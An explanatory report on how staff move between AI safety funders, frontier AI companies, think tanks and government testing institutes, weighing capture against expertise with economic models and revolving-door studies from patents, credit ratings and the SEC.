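# Staff movement between AI safety funders, frontier AI companies, think tanks and government safety institutes

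## The organisations and the kinds of move between them

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It is a young field with few employers, and a fairly small group of people has moved among them. The employers include one large philanthropic funder, a few think tanks and testing groups, and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Since November 2023 they have also included government institutes in Britain and the United States that examine those models. Political scientists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff, in either direction, between public bodies and the organisations those bodies oversee or advise on. In AI, this movement involves more than two kinds of organisation. The funder pays for some of the think tanks, the think tanks advise the governments, and the governments test models that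 the companies hand over largely by choice.

### The funder and the research groups

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It cannot give orders to other organisations, but it can create one with a grant or close one by refusing to renew its funding. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic in 2021.

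The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and writes about AI and national security for officials and congressional staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent nonprofit. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, runs fellowships for newcomers to the field, and has also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. RAND is a much older and larger research organisation that gets most of its income from work for US federal agencies, especially the military. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, for AI and biosecurity research, are a small part of its income. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding them, RAND would lose some programmes, while GovAI might have to find another major funder. None of the three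 has formal authority; their influence depends on officials reading their work, consulting them or hiring their staff.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donation-funded nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. It grew out of a testing project that the researcher Paul Christiano launched after he left OpenAI, where he had run a team, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce press release *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The release announced Christiano's move into government in April 2024. METR can embarrass a company with a bad result, but it needs that company's permission to access a model before release.

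### The companies and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and now runs a for-profit business under a nonprofit foundation, with Microsoft among its largest shareholders. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amazon and Google were among its backers before it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Both companies have the models and the knowledge of how they were made, which the testers need.

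Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which recurs throughout these moves. It has five seats, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust owns a special class of shares that pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter it, and Anthropic expected them to stay out of day-to-day business and deal with extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from a future model. Their power over the board grew in stages. By October 2026, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the Trust, though one of the four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous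 writer on the forum LessWrong.

It is debatable how much control this gives the trustees. The original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and loops complained that the trust agreement was still secret. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the terms of the listing let the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes elect three directors. The Trust has four seats, but according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, a committee of the board can reject the trustees' choice for one designated seat and put the matter to a vote of employees. The founders therefore control three of the board's seven seats, the Trust securely controls three, and Anthropic's staff may end up filling the deciding one.

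### The government institutes

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and it is also a funder, giving out more than £15 million in research grants. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The article also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models.

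Its American counterpart opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI, the name used here, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next resigned after three months, and the centre has since stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear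 that the centre might then soften its findings to please the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as being "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The federal framework for testing models' hacking ability, completed in August 2026, is also voluntary. The White House made another voluntary pact with six large companies in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers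 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

Companies give the institutes access voluntarily, but under some pressure. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) argue in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that being part of government has probably helped the institutes bargain for access, since a company that refuses invites harder rules. Still, the institutes depend on the companies for the models they test, whereas the usual revolving door is between a regulator with legal powers and a firm that fears those powers. OpenAI has even urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could be a sign of good faith or of a company comfortable with its tester. Voluntary testing depends heavily on personal trust, which is one reason it matters who works where.

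### Four kinds of move

Most moves are simple job changes. Jade Leung, now UK AISI's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. People who make such moves bring technical knowledge, contacts and a way of thinking about risk, and they may also bring shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. People who move from government to a company bring knowledge of how officials test and what they plan, and the prospect of a company salary can influence their work before they leave. A similar move took place outside government when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left Anthropic's Trust in August 2026 to become an executive at the company, whose directors he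 had helped to choose (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Holding two posts at once is less common but in one respect more serious, because a current employer can still promote or dismiss someone, whereas a former employer's influence may fade. Information also passes between organisations faster when one person works for both. Some double posts involve no private interest. Leung, for example, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and both of those roles serve the same government. The cases are harder when someone combines a public or advisory role with a role at a company. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who became an Anthropic trustee in October 2026, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

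Some people do government work while an outside body employs or pays them. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to a federal agency and remain the employer. The agency may repay all, some or none of the salary under this arrangement, called an IPA assignment. Fellowships can work similarly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with Open Philanthropy's support, places fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices. In such posts, the outside employer or sponsor has paid for, or at least chosen, someone who exercises some public authority. Job titles seldom reveal the arrangement. When the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the first leaders of the US institute, it said one senior adviser would be on "public service leave" from Stanford University and described the new chief vision officer as the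 current director of a division at the University of Southern California, but it did not state who would pay either man.

A board seat carries formal power, including the power to dismiss a chief executive, and people from the funder and the think tanks have held such seats at the companies. OpenAI's board, whose members included Helen Toner of CSET, used this power on 17 November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it proved limited in practice. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

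Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust pick directors and advise the company's leaders but do not run anything. They bring their own judgement and standing, along with any attachments from their day jobs. The first five trustees were Christiano, Jason Matheny of RAND, and the heads of three charities, one of which, Effective Ventures US, housed projects of the effective altruism movement. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many early funders and researchers of AI safety came from it. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator out of which Open Philanthropy grew. Matheny ran RAND while he was a trustee, so his case involved both holding two posts at once and having a seat with power over a company. RAND also advised the government that was deciding how to treat that company. By October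 2026 only Shah remained of the original five, and his fellow trustees were Stubbs, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The trustees now come from a wider range of backgrounds, though the Trust still draws on think tanks that advise Washington.

### A closed circle or a scarce skill

Critics of this movement describe a closed circle in which people who learned to worry about the same few dangers, often on grants from the same donor, now work in the companies, in the think tanks that write about the companies and in the government institutes that test them. Even without bribery, colleagues who share a background may leave the same questions unasked, and an official may go easy on old friends without noticing. Araujo and colleagues record two complaints about the institutes that fit this account: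 that a narrow focus on safety may crowd out concerns such as fairness and bias, and that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

Defenders reply that governments had nowhere else to recruit. According to the same paper, safety testing of frontier models took off only in late 2022 and early 2023, inside the companies and a few nonprofits. When the institutes opened at the end of 2023, hardly anyone could have gained much experience of the work anywhere else. The pay also suggests that staff did not join out of self-interest, at least in the short run. UK AISI pays at most £145,000 a year below its senior leaders, and many of its staff gave up company packages worth millions for what some called a "tour of duty". A government that refused to hire such people would have to let the companies "mark their own homework", as Sunak put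 it, and take their word for what their models can do.

The scarcity argument is strong for 2023 but weaker for every year since, because institutes can train their own people. Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

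Both accounts can be true of the same move. Someone who leaves a company's safety team for a government institute may be one of the few people able to design a proper test, and may also bring that team's assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for, since they acquired both in the same job. The two accounts do lead to different expectations about what happens after the move.

| | If movement mainly closes the circle | If movement mainly carries scarce skill |
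|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruits share funders, mentors and fellowships; equally able outsiders lose out | Recruits share technical experience; outsiders get in as more people acquire it |
| Official decisions | Tests and rules favour former employers or follow the funder's priorities | Staff treat former employers like any other company, and their tests find more faults |
| Diversity of opinion | Views on which risks matter converge and stay the same whoever the employer is | Staff use similar methods but disagree about risks and policy |

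## How movement could spread assumptions, create conflicts or carry expertise

Economists who model the revolving door usually start with an official who may later work for a company they now oversee. In the exit-incentive account, the official goes easy on the company to win the job. If enough officials do this, the result is regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it oversees rather than the public's. In the skill-signalling account, the official regulates harder to demonstrate talent that companies will pay for. Both accounts concern people leaving government. Explaining what people bring into government from a company, a funder or a circle of friends requires a different body of theory.

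### The pull of the next job

When open bribes are too dangerous, a company can offer an official a later job at a higher wage than anyone else would pay. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call this an implicit bribe. The official has little reason to believe the offer, because by the time they leave government the company already has the lenient report it wanted, and no court will enforce the promise. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains how a company can still make the offer believable.

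In their model, a company wants to sell a product that is worth G to it. With probability q, the product is unsafe and would cause more than G in damage. An official investigates and finds proof of danger if the product is unsafe, but no evidence if it is safe. The official can report the proof or hide it. With probability η, hiding it is impossible; otherwise, hiding it leaves the official worse off by c. The government allows the sale unless it sees proof of danger. Afterwards, the company may hire the official, who could also work for other employers at a going rate.

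The official gains by hiding the proof only if the company beats the going rate by more than c. A company that deals with the government once will never pay that much, since it already has the favour. A company that expects to face a long line of officials might, because each new official can see how it treated the last one. After one broken promise, every later official would report everything. The largest bonus above the going rate that officials can believe in is

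δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the company values future dealings compared with today's. De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with G = 20, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and c = 0.5. At δ = 0.2 the believable bonus is then about 0.43, too little to cover the cost of hiding. At δ = 0.9 it is about 2.8, more than five times that cost.

This works only because hiring is public and later officials can see it. They would not see a secret bribe, so bribing one official would do nothing to persuade the next. Nobody has to propose a deal, so investigators have nothing to find, and the company can always say that it hired the official for their expertise.

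Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives reasons why the prospect of an industry job could instead improve regulation. Officials who hope to work in an industry learn about it, which makes them better regulators in the meantime. They may also regulate more aggressively to show the company how good they are. Even the prospect of collusion can help, because an official who hopes to be rewarded for withholding information about a company must first find that information. The official therefore monitors more closely, and the collusion does not always succeed.

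*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995), which scholars often cite alongside Che, models utility companies and their regulators as players who meet repeatedly. If managers and regulators all leave office at the same time, neither side has much reason to honour an understanding, and the companies invest little. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs give both sides a stake in the future, and investment can rise. The benefit in this model has little to do with displaying skill. It comes from cooperation between the two sides, which the exit-incentive account warns about. The nearest equivalent in AI would be companies that keep handing over their models under voluntary agreements because they know and trust the testers.

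In a hypothetical example, a tester at a government institute finds a serious fault in a company's model shortly before leaving for a private job. The company pays a premium to testers who kept quiet, while other employers reward those who reported faults, because they want people who can find them. Hiding the fault also brings a risk of exposure and a bad conscience. The tester does better by hiding it whenever the premium outweighs the reward, the risk of exposure and the bad conscience combined.

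| Invented case | Premium for silence | Cost of hiding | Reward for showing skill | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company is almost the only employer | £60,000 | £40,000 | £5,000 | Hiding: £20,000 against £5,000 |
| Several companies compete for testers | £60,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 | Reporting: £30,000 against £20,000 |
| Almost the only employer, but a second institute repeats the test | £60,000 | £70,000 | £5,000 | Reporting: £5,000 against a loss of £10,000 |
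| Several companies compete, a second institute repeats the test, and the job comes with fast-rising shares | £200,000 | £70,000 | £30,000 | Hiding: £130,000 against £30,000 |

In AI, institute staff have mixed incentives to go easy on companies they might later join. Companies compete hard for a small number of people, and the British and American institutes can both examine the same model, which makes hiding a fault risky. But company shares have made some staff very rich, and the same few companies return to the institutes with each new model, which makes an unspoken promise of a job believable. Neither institute can forbid a release, however, so a lenient report is worth less to a company than it would be from a drug regulator.

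Tough testing can also be inaccurate, because a tester who is building a reputation has reason to look for striking faults and neglect dull ones. In later work, Brezis describes a further temptation for officials to build up "bureaucratic capital" by helping to create rules so intricate that their knowledge of them becomes valuable to a future employer.

Banning later jobs altogether would remove the exit incentive, but industry would lose people who understand regulation, and the government would have to pay more, since some officials accept a modest salary because they expect a better one later. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, points out that ministries benefit when their staff move on to good jobs, because this helps them recruit, and that Japanese ministries also place people in nonprofits partly funded by government contracts.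 UK AISI, which cannot match company pay, would probably struggle to hire if staff could not return to industry. Nonprofits can also create an exit incentive in AI. An official who hopes to join a think tank that depends on one funder's grants has some reason to favour that funder's priorities, even though the think tank pays far less than a company would.

De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, under which only officials who reported evidence against the company may later join the industry. In their model, this deters capture while still allowing some expertise to move. But they assume that officials cannot invent evidence. Much of AI testing depends on judging how worrying a result is, so this rule would give testers who wanted a company job an incentive to overstate their concerns.

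### A shared outlook without a bribe

Officials who want nothing from an industry might still see things its way, which neither a promised job nor a display of skill explains. The legal scholar James Kwak examined why in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Before the crash of 2008, American bank regulators had repeatedly sided with the banks on disputed questions, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for industry influence that works through shared identity, status and social ties, without any payment or promise.

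Kwak draws on experiments for each of these channels. People favour members of their own group even when the group is arbitrary. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, sorted at random into platoons, trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In a bargaining game, players got better offers if the experimenters had labelled them "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind them, who could watch them work, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who, during an official visit in 2010, introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection agency. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regular regulator.

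The experiments measured only small favours, and Kwak himself extends their findings to national policy. He expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble industry representatives and mix with them socially, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can identify with, and where the issues are so technical that arguments are hard to judge on their merits. Officials who cannot follow the mathematics then have to decide whom to trust. AI safety meets almost all of these conditions. Some testers trained alongside the people whose models they test, and Anthropic has included public trustees in its governance structure with the stated aim of preventing catastrophe.

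Bank regulators shared an admiration for the industry, whereas people in AI safety tend to share alarm about what the industry is building. An institute staffed from that group might be strict with companies about the dangers the group worries about and inattentive to others. Kwak's contrast case, the US Environmental Protection Agency, is a closer comparison than banking. People who apply to work there probably already hold strong views about the environment, and some critics say environmental groups have captured the agency. The corresponding worry in AI would be that a movement or its main funder could capture an institute, with companies gaining only where their interests happen to match the movement's.

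Influence through shared outlooks is also harder to undo than bribery. Kwak observes that a bribed official would switch sides for a better offer, while someone who took up an idea partly because admired people held it may not know where it came from. This also makes the theory hard to test, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalls that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than they need. He still thinks it is a mistake to guard only against bribery just because it is easier to see.

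### Knowledge that governments lack

If everyone knew the same things, officials would have little to hide and companies would have little to teach them. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models with three levels: a government, an agency that works for it, and a company. The agency has discretion because it knows things about the company that the government does not, though it usually knows less than the company does. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models the extreme case, in which officials can build almost no expertise of their own and learn about the field only by watching how the company regulates itself.

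Frontier AI is close to that case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists safeguards he would expect, such as checking training data for security holes, making models resist manipulation, and giving the government models to test before release. He argues that only the developer could take main responsibility for any of them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats agencies' reliance on industry experts as one reason to pass fewer laws about new technology. Agencies could also respond to that reliance by hiring the experts.

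The strongest argument for hiring former company staff is their tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully write down. Suppose a model scores badly on a test of hacking ability. It may be unable to hack, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too few attempts or clumsy instructions. Someone who has trained and tested many such models can often tell which. A manual helps less and is out of date when the next model arrives. Because the companies keep their training methods secret, former staff are one of UK AISI's few sources of this judgement. They can still use it under a confidentiality agreement that stops them from passing on particular secrets.

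Closeness between officials and companies may itself improve the flow of information. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai finds in a formal model that a company has more reason to produce useful information if it can sway an official's views. An official whom nobody could persuade might therefore learn less. Kwak similarly concedes that the relationships that allow cultural capture also help people share information and cooperate.

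The argument from tacit knowledge justifies less than its supporters sometimes claim. It supports employing a former OpenAI engineer, but not letting the engineer keep OpenAI shares or putting them in charge of judging OpenAI when Google's models need testing too. The engineer may also bring the company's assumptions about what to test for.

### What twenty agreeing advisers are worth

If advisers share assumptions, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement then carries less information than their number suggests. Statisticians can put a figure on the loss. Suppose that n advisers each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, and that a minister takes the average. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. Let every adviser's error have the same variance (the average squared size of the error) and let r be the correlation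 between any two advisers' errors, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they make the same mistake every time. The variance of the average is then one adviser's variance multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With fully independent advisers it would be one adviser's variance divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

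Twenty advisers are equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, but only about 1.9 when r is 0.5. At 0.5, adding more people of the same kind barely helps, since forty advisers are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones and no number of them could be equivalent to more than two. Adding one outsider who is just as accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the original twenty from 1.9 to 2.9 if the minister gave that person about a third of the weight. If the minister weighted all twenty-one people equally, the figure would rise only to 2.1.

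Kwak gives an example of officials giving too little weight to an outsider's view. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading scholars of finance, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. A Federal Reserve vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change. Kwak suggests appointing official devil's advocates inside agencies, so that officials would at least have to answer the dissenter.

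The formula rests on strong assumptions. Real advisers differ in accuracy, and two people from the same team surely have more closely related errors than two who only share a funder. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, while much advice is a choice of topic or a yes-or-no answer. Most importantly, nobody has measured r for AI safety advisers. Measuring it would take many predictions from each adviser on questions whose answers are now known, and the questions that matter most, about catastrophes that have never happened, are the slowest to settle. The figures of 0.1 and 0.5 are illustrations, and the true value could lie outside that range.

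### Selection and influence

People who move between a funder, a company and an institute may think alike because of selection or influence. Selection happens when organisations choose people who already hold similar views, or when such people apply for the same jobs. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency who cared about the environment before they applied are an example. Influence means that people acquire the views at work, as bank regulators would if years of meetings with bankers led them to see the world as bankers do.

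A single survey cannot separate selection, where people who join a company already share its views, from influence, where their views change after they join. A comparison over time can. A study could measure how strongly policy researchers supported compulsory testing of models, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they moved to a frontier AI company. It could also measure support over the same years among researchers with similar training and jobs who stayed where they were. If the movers went from 60 to 45 and the stayers from 70 to 65, the groups would end 20 points apart. Ten of those points existed before anyone moved, which suggests selection. The movers' support also fell by 10 points more than the stayers' did, and that difference is the estimate of influence. Without the stayers for comparison, an observer would attribute the movers' whole 15-point fall to the company, although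 support also fell among researchers who did not move.

Comparing people who move with people who stay can still mislead, because some people change jobs after their views have already begun to shift. Researchers would need records from several years before the move to check whether both groups' views were changing in the same way. Employees may also write differently in public because their employer expects it, without having changed their minds, so a confidential survey would be better evidence than blog posts. A more reliable test would compare fellows who narrowly won a place in government with finalists who narrowly missed one, since luck accounts for much of the difference between them.

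An employer can influence its staff's views without capturing them. A researcher who joins a company and becomes less worried about AI risk may have grown fond of the company, or may have seen evidence that outsiders lack. To tell which, one can check whether newcomers' predictions become more accurate and whether they ever change their minds in ways that are inconvenient for their employer.

Whether shared views come from selection or influence matters most when choosing remedies. If selection is the cause, a government should recruit more widely. A cooling-off period, a set time after leaving office during which former officials may not take certain jobs, would do nothing about views they already held at university. If influence is the cause, shorter postings and regular contact with critics have more promise. The cause hardly matters to a minister weighing today's advice, because shared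 errors reduce the value of agreement by the same amount whether the advisers arrived with them or picked them up from one another.

### When former colleagues agree

Under the formula, agreement among advisers who have worked together still has some value. Even at a correlation of 1, the worst case, twenty advisers count as one independent opinion, and one competent opinion is useful.

The correlation in the formula is also between errors, and agreement alone is weak evidence of correlated errors. Twenty engineers who calculate that a bridge will hold may agree because they all learned from the same textbook, or because they are right. A shared employer doesn't reliably produce shared views either. The people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic had been colleagues of those who stayed. Two strangers who read the same books and applied to the same funder may still make the same mistakes.

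Experience can make up for much lost independence. If twenty insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and twenty outsiders' errors have a correlation of only 0.1 but are typically twice as large, the insiders' average is slightly more accurate. If the outsiders' errors were only one and a half times as large, their average would be clearly more accurate. Which group a government should listen to therefore depends on how much practical knowledge improves the insiders' judgement, which cannot be determined from their job histories.

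Shared backgrounds matter less when others can check a claim. When UK AISI's testers get past a chatbot's safeguards, the company can repeat the attack, so it makes no difference who trained the testers or who their friends are. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within ten years this way, and a dozen former colleagues who give similar figures may all be repeating one original guess.

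The inference is strongest where everyone shares a bias. The formula assumes that errors scatter on both sides of the truth. If every adviser holds shares in the company under discussion, their estimates may all be too high or all too low, and averaging removes none of that shared bias, however many advisers there are. Averaging also can't help with a danger that nobody in the group thought to test for, because there are no estimates of it to average.

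## Statistical studies of revolving doors in other sectors

Economists have tested these theories in fields where officials make thousands of similar decisions and public records show who later hired them. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) observes that scholars' view of revolving doors can change with the agency they study. Some of the disagreement disappears once one separates how officials treat companies in general from how they treat the company that later hires them.

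### Telling favouritism from a good match

Government examiners decide whether to grant American patents. Most inventors pay a law firm to write and argue their applications, and many examiners leave after a few years to join one of these firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, asked whether examiners favour the firms that later hire them.

A patent examiner has the opportunity and the motive to favor law firms that might hire them. The cover sheet on the patent office's letters shows the examiner's name and the law firm's, and has no space for the inventor's employer. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but usually does so without much checking. At 2024 rates, examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

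Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over one million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who handled them. They then used lists of everyone licensed to represent inventors to see where former examiners went to work. The patent office granted 63% of the applications.

A simple comparison of law firms' success rates would have missed any favouritism by patent examiners. Finnegan Henderson hired 48 examiners, more than any other firm, yet only 54% of its applications succeeded, the lowest rate among the 22 firms that hired most often, possibly because its clients had harder cases. Examiners who left for law firms granted patents at a rate about 4.5 percentage points higher than those who stayed, but they did so for firms of every kind, so this comparison does not show favouritism towards particular firms either.

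Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at pairs of examiner and firm. These invented figures show how the method works:

| Invented grant rates | Firm X | Firm Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A, who later joins Firm X | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Examiner B, who joins neither firm | 64% | 60% | 4 points |

Examiner A is more generous than B to both firms, perhaps because A is easygoing, and Firm X does better than Firm Y with both examiners, perhaps because X has good clients. Neither explains why X's advantage is 12 points with A and only 4 with B. The 8-point difference is the estimate of special treatment. In the real data, the calculation includes a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, for every examiner and every firm, and measures what remains when an examiner handles an application from a future employer.

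With both sets of baselines, examiners' grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3.4 to 13.5 points, so it is fairly certain that examiners favoured these firms, but uncertain by how much. Across all the versions of the analysis that Tabakovic and Wollmann ran, the relative increase in the grant rate was between 12.6% and 17.6%.

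A good match between examiner and firm could produce the same unexplained difference. Examiner A might admire Firm X's work, and so both approve more of its applications and want a job there. Or Firm X might submit unusually strong applications in A's specialism and later hire A for that expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann used several features of the patent office to test these explanations, neither of which involves a favour.

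The patent office sorts applications into very narrow technical units, one of which handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives, and assigns them more or less at random among the unit's examiners. Examiners therefore cannot pick out a particular firm's easiest applications, and firms cannot steer their best ones to a particular examiner.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also used location as a test. An examiner who took a job in Chicago probably considered several firms there, and did not know in advance which would have a vacancy. The study therefore excluded applications from the firm that hired the examiner and looked at other firms nearby. Examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, and 2.3 percentage points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Admiration for the future employer would not explain the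 higher grant rates for its neighbours.

The special treatment also varied with the job market. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in a strong year such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009. The special treatment averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners have more to gain from pleasing a possible employer when the economy improves, but they have no obvious reason to sincerely think so much better of a firm's work.

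Cause and effect could also be reversed. An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm, approve them, and want a job there as a result. To rule this out, Tabakovic and Wollmann used where examiners had studied, which shaped their job preferences before they saw any applications. Examiners tend to find jobs near their old universities. Those who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near their universities, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. If the cause were loyalty to the area, the stayers should have shown it too. This comparison doesn't fully rule out loyalty, because the people who leave may be those with the strongest ties to the area.

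Citations provide a final check, since later patents cite useful earlier ones and citations are therefore a rough measure of quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations. If those firms had simply submitted better applications, their patents should have received at least as many citations as others. Examiners also narrowed these patents less. Negotiation with the patent office usually adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for future employers.

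No obvious innocent explanation accounts for the findings on neighbours, the job market, universities and citations together. This makes the study the best evidence of favouritism in the literature, though it does not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think examiners' reluctance to annoy someone they may soon ask for a job is enough to explain the favouritism. They also decline to recommend a ban on such moves. Their figures give some support to that caution, because the patents that leavers granted to other applicants received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The leavers seem to have been better than average at the job, although they were also biased towards a few firms.

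### Skilled in general, soft on one employer

Credit analysts show a similar mixture. Analysts at rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and they often leave to work for companies they have graded. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes an interview in which the former congressman Barney Frank argued that criticising a company and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

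*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) tested whether credit rating analysts inflate ratings for companies that later hire them, by comparing the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. When a company's finances improve, every agency should raise its rating. If only the analyst who is about to join the company does so, the change probably comes from the analyst. The study found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, and found no sign that the same analysts inflated ratings for other companies. Market measures of the companies' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

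ProMarket reports that in Elisabeth Kempf's study of Moody's analysts, those who later joined investment banks rated their future employers' securities about as well as other securities on average, but did worse on them in their last year at the agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that Kempf also found these analysts more accurate overall. Frank's remark therefore seems to describe the months before a move better than the years before it. An average over someone's whole time in a post can easily hide a lapse that short.

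The best-known evidence for the skill-signalling account comes from research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. Counting victories would have revealed little because 93% of the cases were settled, so the paper uses three other measures: how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally, which antagonises influential people.

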